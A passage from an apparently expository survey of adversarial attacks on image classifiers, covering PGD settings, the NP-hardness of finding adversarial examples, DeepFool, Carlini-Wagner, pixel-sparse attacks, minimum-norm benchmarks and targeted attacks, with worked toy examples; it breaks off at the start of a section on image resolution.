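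An attack keeps overshooting the peaks if its steps are too large, and runs out of steps before reaching one if they are too small. $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ move a pixel by at most $T\alpha$. A random start can put a pixel at one end of its allowed range when the best value is at the other end, $2\varepsilon$ away, so a safe choice makes $T\alpha$ at least $2\varepsilon$. Durgule's settings, 20 steps of $\varepsilon/4$, let a pixel move by up to $5\varepsilon$ in total.

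*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that ten-step PGD with a step size of $\alpha = 0.01$ was weaker than FGSM in tests on cybersecurity classifiers. PGD got stronger as the step size grew, and overtook FGSM at about 0.05. The paper attributes PGD's weakness to the repeated projection. For a budget of 0.3, one of those the paper discusses, a simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 cover a distance of only 0.1, while FGSM covers the full 0.3 in one step.

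Adding steps strengthens the attack until the loss levels off. Mądry and colleagues measured this on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on PGD examples, a defence known as adversarial training. With a budget of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Much longer runs tend to add little. *MemLoss* (2025) reports the same accuracy, 52.10%, after 500 and 1,000 steps on another adversarially trained network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut its attacks from 100 steps to 40 on the grounds that vulnerable images usually fail early and the rest rarely fail later.

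Restarting from a different point helps when a run gets stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy under a single 40-step run. Accuracy fell to 90.4% when they made twenty such runs from different starting points and counted an image as misclassified if any run succeeded. With twenty runs of 100 steps, it fell to 89.3%. The longer runs may have done better partly because the step size was 0.01, so 40 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.4, while the allowed range was 0.6 wide.

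Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. The attacker keeps a running total $g$, with $\mu$ controlling how much of the past to retain, and steps along its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}$$

Momentum smooths out erratic gradients and can carry the attack past a minor peak, but it can also delay a necessary change of direction. In the two-pixel example with $\mu = 1$, momentum would push the second pixel on to 0.8 before turning back, and the attack would succeed at the fourth step instead of the third.

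Iterative attacks almost always succeed against an undefended network. Tao and colleagues attacked ResNet-34, a common image classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ten steps and a budget of 8/255. The basic iterative method fooled it on 99.6% of the photographs, PGD on 98.7%, and the momentum attack on 100%. PGD probably came last because every attack used steps of $\varepsilon/10$, which are too short to cross the allowed range from a random start. Momentum is useful mainly because its adversarial examples more often fool other models too.

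Tao and colleagues also note that steps of fixed size along the sign of the gradient may never settle on a maximum, even when the loss has only one peak. The two-pixel attack has this problem. AdaMI, their attack, shrinks its steps over time and scales each pixel's movement by a running average of past momentum. They prove that it converges if the loss has a single peak, which is a strong assumption for a deep network. On ResNet-34 it could only match the momentum attack's 100% success rate. Auto-PGD, a widely used variant, also uses momentum. When progress stalls, it halves its step size and resumes from the best point so far, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains.

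Goyal and Chaudhari halve the step after every iteration, starting at $\varepsilon$. This lowered the accuracy of Inception v3 to 0.9%, compared with 2.5% for the basic iterative method. But their published algorithm has no projection, and steps of $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon/2$, $\varepsilon/4$ and so on can add up to almost $2\varepsilon$. The new method may have lowered accuracy further because it could make larger changes.

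### The cost of an attack

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as all of FGSM. A run of 20 steps therefore takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM, and Durgule's evaluation, which used three starting points, took about 60 times as much. The strongest attack in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST tests, with 100 steps and 20 starts, needed up to 2,000 gradients per image. These figures are upper limits if the attacker stops as soon as the label changes.

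The variants take similar amounts of time per step. On a single graphics card, Tao and colleagues' ten-step attacks on ResNet-34 took 21.3 seconds with PGD, 20.9 seconds with momentum and 23.8 seconds with AdaMI.

### Why is the search easy if the problem is NP-hard?

Durgule's undefended network classified 91.6% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. Under 20-step PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it classified none of them correctly. Durgule also followed the attack step by step on 3,000 pictures that the network had classified correctly. The failures were concentrated immediately after the first step.

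In theory, finding an adversarial example within a fixed budget can be extremely hard. It is a case of a more general problem, which is to determine whether a ReLU network has any input within given limits that produces an output within given limits. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

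The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold. Every variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause becomes a small piece of network that computes

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

For each clause of the 3SAT puzzle, the network computes a value that equals 1 if at least one of the clause's three inputs is 1, and 0 if they are all 0. If a clause needs a variable to be false, the network first replaces $x$ with $1 - x$. The network then adds up these values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the input solves the puzzle. Since inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, additional ReLUs force them to stay close to 0 or 1. A fast method that worked for every ReLU network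 would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in this proof, including its failure to limit how many digits a solution might need. They repaired the gaps and showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which can be on or off. With all their states fixed, the network is linear, and a standard method, linear programming, finds the answer quickly. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allows about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations, though the solver can skip most of them in practice.

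NP-hardness describes the worst case. A network built from a difficult 3SAT puzzle may have only one suitable input, or none, and the gradient may not help the search. An undefended image classifier is much easier to attack, because many perturbations fool it and the attacker needs only one. The attacker also doesn't have to prove that an image has no adversarial example, which requires an exact solver to rule out every combination of ReLU states.

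For random two-layer networks, Bubeck and colleagues proved that a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely, 2020) proves that gradient descent with small enough steps also succeeds, for most inputs, on most random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower from input to output. Trained networks can also be vulnerable. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) identifies settings in which training produces a two-layer ReLU network that small changes can fool, even though a robust network that fits the same training data exists.

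Even the exact problem can be manageable when the budget is small, because many ReLUs then cannot change state. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used this to examine networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier and a budget of 0.1, the solver found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test digits and proved that the rest had none. It also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack, so a failed PGD run doesn't show that an image is safe. Exact methods still take exponential time and struggle with deep networks, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

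### What 100,000 restarts found

Mądry and colleagues needed to know how reliable PGD was because they wanted to train networks against it. They wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S}\; J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the data. In the inner problem, the attacker searches $S$ for the perturbation that gives the highest loss. In the outer problem, the defender chooses parameters that keep this highest loss low. If the defender succeeds, no allowed perturbation does much harm. But if the attack used in training misses the worst perturbations, the defender may wrongly believe that the network is safe.

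The loss of a deep network has many peaks, so PGD could easily stop on a low one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, starting from 100,000 random points within the budget for each image, until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the adversarially trained ones had much lower losses.

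The runs had found more than one peak. The final points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line from one peak to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. An attacker who only needs a high loss can therefore start almost anywhere, at least on these networks.

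From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no "first-order" attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find significantly higher peaks than PGD. They compare the idea to cryptography, which usually aims for security against attackers with limited computing power. If the conjecture holds, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack.

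### Does PGD stand for all gradient attacks?

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist where random starts rarely lead. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) describes networks on which the starting point mattered a great deal. An MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, had an accuracy of 70.6% under PGD with the usual 40 steps of 0.01 and one start. Accuracy fell to 39.0% with 200 steps of about 0.2, and to 5.0% when the attack also used 10,000 starts. On a network trained with a related method, the attack reached a high loss on some images only after a lucky start. The narrow range of final losses is therefore a property of particular networks, and an attacker cannot assume it.

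These results are consistent with the conjecture, because the successful attack was still PGD. They also show that saying a network withstands PGD means little unless the attack's settings are reported. An adversarially trained MNIST network was much more robust in the same tests, but the strongest settings still cut its accuracy from 95.2% to 88.0%, more than doubling its errors.

A high loss also doesn't guarantee a wrong prediction, which is what the attacker wants. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image. In the first, the correct label has a probability of 30.3% and the best wrong label 20.2%, so the model is still right, with a loss of 1.20. In the second, the correct label has 34.7% but one wrong label has 57.5%, so the model is wrong even though the loss is lower, at 1.06. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct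 label, so PGD can lower that probability while spreading the rest over several wrong labels, none of which becomes more probable than the correct one.

Liu and colleagues' attack, sequential difference maximization (SDM), first lowers the probability of the correct label, then lowers those of the less likely wrong labels in turn, so that one wrong label can overtake the correct one. On an adversarially trained ResNet-34 with a budget of 8/255, SDM succeeded on 58.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 56.6% for PGD and 57.3% for Auto-PGD. Each attack used 500 steps in total. On a network with a different defence, SDM led PGD by about six percentage points. Auto-PGD did slightly better than SDM at budgets of 16/255 and above in Liu and colleagues' own results, although they describe SDM as the best at every budget.

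SDM is a first-order attack, since it uses only gradients, and it finds adversarial examples that PGD misses. The conjecture may still hold as literally stated, because it is about how high the loss gets, and the examples that only SDM found had a lower average loss than PGD's failed attempts. But the conjecture then offers less security than it seemed to, because a network can withstand the attack that reaches the highest loss and still fail against another one.

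Durgule also warns against using the loss to measure robustness, but on weaker evidence. The two adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks had similar average losses at the end of their PGD runs, 0.39 and 0.44, but their accuracies under attack at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ were 8.4% and 68.2%. The losses came from attacks at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where the networks' accuracies were also similar (73.0% and 75.3%), so similar losses would be expected.

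## How is the smallest change that fools a model found?

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD tests whether a change of size at most $\varepsilon$ makes a model fail, but it doesn't find the smallest change that does. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that would make the model output a chosen wrong label $t$.

An optimiser can't work with the condition "the model answers $t$" directly, because the condition either holds or fails and has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the loss for label $t$, which falls as the model moves towards that answer, and added a penalty for size:

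$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\|\delta\| + J(\theta, x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily larger changes are penalised. If it is too high, the perturbation stays too small to switch the label, and if it is too low, the label switches but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attacker solves the problem for a series of values of $c$ (a line search) and keeps the smallest perturbation that switches the label. For each value, Szegedy and colleagues ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses its last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and can keep every variable within fixed limits.

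This would find the smallest change exactly if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped). A deep network's loss isn't convex, so the optimiser may stop at a low point that isn't the lowest. The change it finds fools the model, but its size is only an upper bound because a smaller change may also work. The same is true of all the faster attacks below.

L-BFGS was also slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that it took more than 50 seconds per image for one CIFAR-10 network on a 2015 laptop. The paper's own attack took 1.1 seconds and found slightly smaller perturbations.

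### DeepFool: measuring the distance to the boundary

DeepFool starts from the fact that the smallest change is easy to calculate for a linear model. With two labels and a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the label switches where the score is zero, which is a flat surface. The shortest way there is straight along $w$, and the distance is

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

In the toy model with four pixels, the gibbon logit minus the panda logit has weights −4, 1, 3 and −2, whose L2 norm is √30, or about 5.48. This difference is −1 for the original photograph, so the boundary between panda and gibbon is 1/5.48, or about 0.18, away. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is (−0.13, 0.03, 0.10, −0.07), which makes both logits 1.47. The earlier hand-made attack had a length of 0.3.

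With more than two labels, DeepFool repeats the calculation for each wrong label and moves the input toward the nearest boundary. Ostrich is 2 logits behind panda, and the weights for that pair have a norm of 4, so its boundary is 0.5 away. That is farther than gibbon's, so the attack targets gibbon. For an L∞ budget, the L1 norm of the weights replaces the L2 norm. The gibbon boundary is then 1/10 away, and the attack changes every pixel by 0.1.

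When the boundary is curved, DeepFool pretends that the model is linear at the current point, jumps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats. Suppose a model has two pixels and the score

$$s(x) = 2x_2 - 4(1-x_1)^2 - 1$$

| Point | Pixels | Slopes there | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500, 0.500 | 4.0, 2.0 | −1.000 |
| After step 1 | 0.700, 0.600 | 2.4, 2.0 | −0.160 |
| After step 2 | 0.739, 0.633 | 2.1, 2.0 | −0.006 |
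| After a 2% stretch | 0.744, 0.635 | | 0.009 |

Each step falls slightly short because the slope flattens on the way. Such steps can keep approaching the boundary without ever crossing it, so DeepFool lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% at the end. The result here has a length of 0.279, while the nearest point on the boundary is 0.269 away. DeepFool is greedy, meaning it takes the shortest route from its current point at each step, and these steps may not add up to the shortest route from the original image.

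On real networks, DeepFool typically needed fewer than three steps. For GoogLeNet, the L2 norm of its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because FGSM is designed for L∞ and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one $\varepsilon$ for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they also measured L∞, DeepFool's changes were still about two to three times smaller than FGSM's.

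### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to Szegedy's formulation and tested each of its parts. They wanted the smallest perturbations they could get and were willing to pay for them in computing time. Their L2 attack minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

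where $z_i$ is the logit for label $i$. The function $g$ measures how far the target label trails the best other label. In the toy photograph, with gibbon as the target, it is 2 − 1 = 1. After the hand-made attack it would be 1.1 − 1.7 = −0.6, since gibbon is then ahead.

The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed every other logit before the attack stops trying to widen the gap. With $\kappa = 0$, the value −0.6 counts as 0, so the optimiser starts shrinking the perturbation, whose size is the only thing left to reduce. With $\kappa = 1$, it would keep widening the gap until gibbon's logit was 1 higher than the next highest. Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa = 0$ to find the smallest change, and higher values for examples meant to fool other models as well.

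**Keeping pixels valid.** Carlini and Wagner let the optimiser change a new variable $w$, unrelated to the weights above, and computed each pixel from it:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. For example, a $w$ of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, and a $w$ of 2 gives 0.982. The attacker can therefore use any optimiser, including those that can't handle limits. Clipping the pixels after each step is simpler, but it interferes with optimisers that rely on momentum. In the tests, the choice made little difference. With the logit objective and random targets on MNIST, the average perturbation had a length of 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with clipping.

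**Choosing $c$.** Here $c$ multiplies the objective instead of the size, so a higher value makes success more likely. In the toy model, leaving out ostrich and the pixel limits, the best trade-off at $c = 0.05$ closes only three-quarters of the gap between panda and gibbon, so the attack fails. From $c = 1/15$ upwards, the best trade-off lies exactly on the boundary. In a deep network, a high $c$ does harm because the first steps reduce the objective without keeping the perturbation small. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1, but the perturbations got larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search to find the smallest $c$ that worked. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best one from any $c$, and in 98% it was within 30%.

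**Optimiser and rounding.** Plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam all found equally good perturbations, but Adam found them much faster. Adam gives each variable its own step size, based on running averages of its past gradients. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attack rounds each value to the nearest whole number. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation. When that happened, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again, and this always succeeded. The correction was necessary because, on Inception v3, the L∞ version of the attack needed an average maximum change of only 0.004 to cause some error, which is about one step of an 8-bit file.

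The L∞ version also needed a different size penalty. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for a second pixel that has changed almost as much, and the optimiser alternates between shrinking one and the other. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fell below it.

### Why did cross-entropy do badly?

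Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST. The table shows three of them, with random target labels and the tanh variable. The last two columns give the slope of each objective as the gap closes, calculated for a model with two labels in which the correct label starts 14 logits ahead.

| Objective | Success | Average L2 size when successful | Slope at the original image | Slope at the boundary |
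|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.35 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 55% | 4.03 | 0.0000008 | 0.25 |
| Logit margin ($g$ with $\kappa = 0$) | 100% | 3.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, was the worst of the objectives that always succeeded. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of all seven, but two objectives based on the difference between probabilities failed more than half the time.

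Their explanation is that the size of the gradient changes greatly between the original image and the adversarial example. Along this path, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They report an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. The attack needs a $c$ of around a million to move at all. Once it has moved a little, the gradient is so much larger that, with the same $c$, the penalty for size has almost no effect, and the optimiser moves quickly in whichever direction the objective falls fastest. No single $c$ suits both ends of the path. The logit margin avoids this problem because its slope stays about the same all the way.

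This explanation is convincing for the objective in the second row, where the average $c$ was about a million. It is less convincing for cross-entropy, although Carlini and Wagner apply it to both. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the probability, which cancels most of the flattening, as the table shows. A likelier problem is that cross-entropy keeps rewarding further progress after the label has switched, while the logit margin stops. In the toy model with $c = 1$, the change with the best trade-off is 2.6 times as long as necessary under cross-entropy and exactly the right length under the logit margin. Cross-entropy can match that only if the search finds almost exactly the right $c$.

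### What the attack costs

For each image and target, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ and ran up to 10,000 iterations of Adam for each, for a total of up to 200,000 forward and backward passes. That is 10,000 times as many as a 20-step PGD run. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 iterations, and Carlini and Wagner ran the rest "for completeness". Even with these extra iterations, no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

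"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" looked for the smallest change that produces any wrong label by attacking all nine wrong labels in turn and keeping the result closest to the original image. The average L2 size of the change was 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, and 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11. The attack also succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped earlier attacks.

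### Changing as few pixels as possible

The L0 norm counts a pixel as changed whether its value changes by 0.01 or by 1. It therefore has no useful gradient, and L0 attacks have to choose which pixels to change in some other way.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, adds pixels greedily. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, compute how fast each output changes with each pixel, a table of slopes called the Jacobian. A pixel is useful if brightening it raises the target label's output and lowers the total of the others. Its saliency is the product of those two effects, and it is zero if either goes the wrong way:

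$$S_i = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \left|\sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Very few pixels pass both tests alone, so the attack searches for pairs. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel raises the target by 5 but raises the others by 0.1, and a second lowers the target by 0.5 but lowers the others by 6. Neither passes alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9, for a saliency of about 26.6. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the slopes and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of pixels.

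On MNIST, this attack forced the chosen label 97.1% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels (about 32 of 784). Searching all pairs of pixels is feasible for images that small. For an Inception v3 photograph with 268,203 input values, Carlini and Wagner estimated that the search would take about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations per step, and they counted the attack as failing on ImageNet.

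Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack shrinks the set of pixels it changes instead of growing it. It first runs their L2 attack on the whole image. Then it finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, permanently restores its original value, and runs the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels. It stops when the L2 attack fails. With random target labels on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 to 56 for two versions of JSMA. It also worked on ImageNet, where it was the first published L0 attack to force a chosen label.

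In the extreme case, changing a single pixel is enough. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) found that this could push 68.36% of CIFAR-10 test images and 16.04% of ImageNet images to at least one wrong label. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels with about 16.8 million possible colours each, so trying all 17 billion options is impractical. Su and colleagues instead used differential evolution, a search method that doesn't need gradients. As *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes, the search starts with 400 candidates, each consisting of a pixel's position and its new red, green and blue values. It combines old candidates to make new ones, and a new candidate replaces an old one if it fools the model better.

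One-pixel attacks show that a classifier's answer can depend on a single pixel. But they succeed far more often on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, which suggests that small images account for much of their success, since one pixel is a much larger share of a CIFAR-10 image. Later research hasn't settled how far the results carry over. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 studies published up to February 2026 and found that differential evolution is still the dominant method, that researchers rely too heavily on toy benchmarks, and that studies measure success inconsistently.

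### When is the smallest change worth finding?

A minimum-change attack is rarely worth the effort for an attacker, who does better to use the largest change allowed. It is more useful for measuring a model, because it gives a distance for each image instead of only showing whether the attack succeeds at one $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the smallest changes found for five images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. The model's accuracy under attack is 60% at a budget of 0.5 and 20% at a budget of 1, and the accuracy at any other budget can be calculated from the same five numbers. A fixed-budget attack would have to be run again for each budget.

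The whole curve matters when one model is better at small budgets and another at large ones. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 models at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved at least five places as the budget changed. With L∞ budgets on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places. But only one pair of models had L∞ curves that crossed beyond the standard budget, so a ranking at that budget may hold reasonably well for larger ones.

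A crude estimate of the distance can also mislead. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness during this training with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM estimates exaggerated the improvement and did not show an initial drop in robustness that the DeepFool estimates showed.

### Faster attacks since 2018

Newer attacks avoid the search over $c$ by adjusting the perturbation's allowed size during a single run. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced DDN, which uses the gradient only to choose a direction and sets the length separately. At each step, DDN makes the perturbation slightly shorter if the current image fools the model and slightly longer if it doesn't. DDN matched the best L2 attacks of the time in far fewer iterations.

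The fast minimum-norm attack, or FMN, extended this approach to L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L∞. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) reports smaller perturbations than earlier attacks for those three norms, and about equal ones for L2. FMN starts with no limit on the perturbation's size (*HO-FMN*, 2024). It then alternates between two steps. The first tightens the limit, $\varepsilon$, while the image still fools the model, and the second improves the perturbation within the current $\varepsilon$. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) instead generalises DeepFool to make it more accurate with a moderate amount of computation.

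In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They recorded the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image, then scored each attack by how close it came to those smallest perturbations, with 100% meaning it matched them all. DDN scored highest for L2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, tying with Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10 at 92.9%. The newer σ-zero scored highest for L0, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. One implementation of DeepFool took about a thirteenth of DDN's time on CIFAR-10 but scored only 40.6%, because the perturbations it found were often much larger than the smallest known.

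The Carlini-Wagner attack didn't reach the top five for L2 or L∞. Cinà and colleagues had to cut its default number of steps to fit the limit, so this result reflects its efficiency, and it might do better with all its steps. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and none of the winners used a fixed step size. Implementation also mattered a great deal. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 norm, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in another library, which restarted the attack five times by default and so used up the limit.

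No single attack found the smallest change for every image, so Scionis and colleagues combined several. They chose the mixture using 17 defended models and tested it on 13 others, with a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. The largest total is only 3% of Carlini and Wagner's maximum for one target, if forward and backward passes count separately. They compared the mixture with AutoAttack, the field's standard set of four attacks, which tests one $\varepsilon$ at a time and so had to run at ten values of $\varepsilon$ to produce a curve. Over the whole curve, the 12,000-pass mixture did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models for L1, 12 for L2 and 10 for L∞.

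At the single standard budget, the mixture's advantage was smaller. For L2, it lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. For L∞, AutoAttack remained ahead by 0.2 points and needed fewer than 7,000 passes per image.

Even the smallest allowance of passes can be enough to reject a weak defence. Extra passes can only uncover smaller perturbations, so they never raise a model's measured accuracy. In one L∞ comparison, a model's accuracy curve after 4,000 passes lay below a rival's after 12,000, so Scionis and colleagues could rule the model out without running the other 8,000.

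## How much more does it cost to force a chosen wrong answer?

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label $y$, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for the label $t$ that the attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner write the targeted version of FGSM as

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\right)$$

The loss now uses the target label, and the plus sign has become a minus. PGD changes in the same way and keeps its projection. The Carlini-Wagner attack already takes a target.

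A targeted attack usually needs a larger change because the target must score higher than every other label, not only the correct one. In the toy photograph with four pixels, the nearest image that the model calls a gibbon is 0.18 away in the L2 norm. A change of length 0.5 can make ostrich tie with panda, but gibbon then scores higher than both. The shortest change that makes ostrich tie with both panda and gibbon has length 0.57, about three times the distance to gibbon. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the same obstacle in image classifiers, where the regions of other labels can lie between the original label's region and the target's.

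Gibbon also defeats a single gradient step. Targeted FGSM brightens the third pixel and darkens the others, which lowers panda's logit but raises gibbon's and ostrich's by the same amount. Ostrich therefore stays behind gibbon however large $\varepsilon$ is. Three steps of 0.2 succeed if every pixel may take any value from 0 to 1:

| Point | Pixels | Panda logit | Gibbon logit | Ostrich logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
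| Original | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| After step 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| After step 2 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| After step 3 | 0.7, 0.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The attack first darkens the first pixel to get past panda, then brightens it to get past gibbon.

Real networks behave similarly. Carlini and Wagner searched for any $\varepsilon$ at which targeted FGSM would produce a randomly chosen label. They found one for 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. The basic iterative method succeeded on 100%, 100% and 99%, respectively.

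### Easy and hard targets

Some wrong labels are much easier to force than others, so Carlini and Wagner report three figures. The average case uses a random wrong label. The best case, which amounts to an untargeted attack, uses the label that needed the smallest change, and the worst case uses the one that needed the largest.

| Images and norm | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label | Random ÷ easiest | Hardest ÷ easiest |
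|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2, test of the logit margin | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| MNIST, L2, finished attack | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, finished attack | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, L2, finished attack | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, L∞, finished attack | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, L0, finished attack | 48 pixels | 410 pixels | 5,200 pixels | 8.5 | 108 |

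Every attack in the table succeeded on 100% of images, even with the hardest label. The first row comes from the comparison of objectives. The finished attack, which can also start from several random points, reduced the size of the change needed for the hardest MNIST label by more than half, but for the easiest by only 30%. Hard labels may therefore seem to need larger changes partly because the search was poor.

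The CIFAR-10 model was only 80% accurate, and each image it already got wrong counts as a best-case change of zero. Without those images, the easiest label would require a change of about 0.21, so the ratios would be smaller. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 of the 999 wrong labels, so the true gap between the changes needed for the easiest and hardest labels is probably larger than the table shows.

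The choice of norm matters even more. On ImageNet, forcing the hardest label requires a change 2.5 times as large as forcing the easiest in L∞, but 108 times as many changed pixels in L0. The 5,200 pixels changed for the hardest label are still only about 6% of the image. Carlini and Wagner say that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to force any label, but that is a change of 0.004, and their averages for random and hardest labels are higher.

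### The same images at four resolutions

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much harder targeted attacks are than untargeted ones at different image resolutions. They used three image collections: VegSeed (photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (photographs of 30 dishes) and ResynthDB (pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator). They scaled every image down to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels square, which reduced the number of input values from 480,000 to 12,288 while keeping the content the same.

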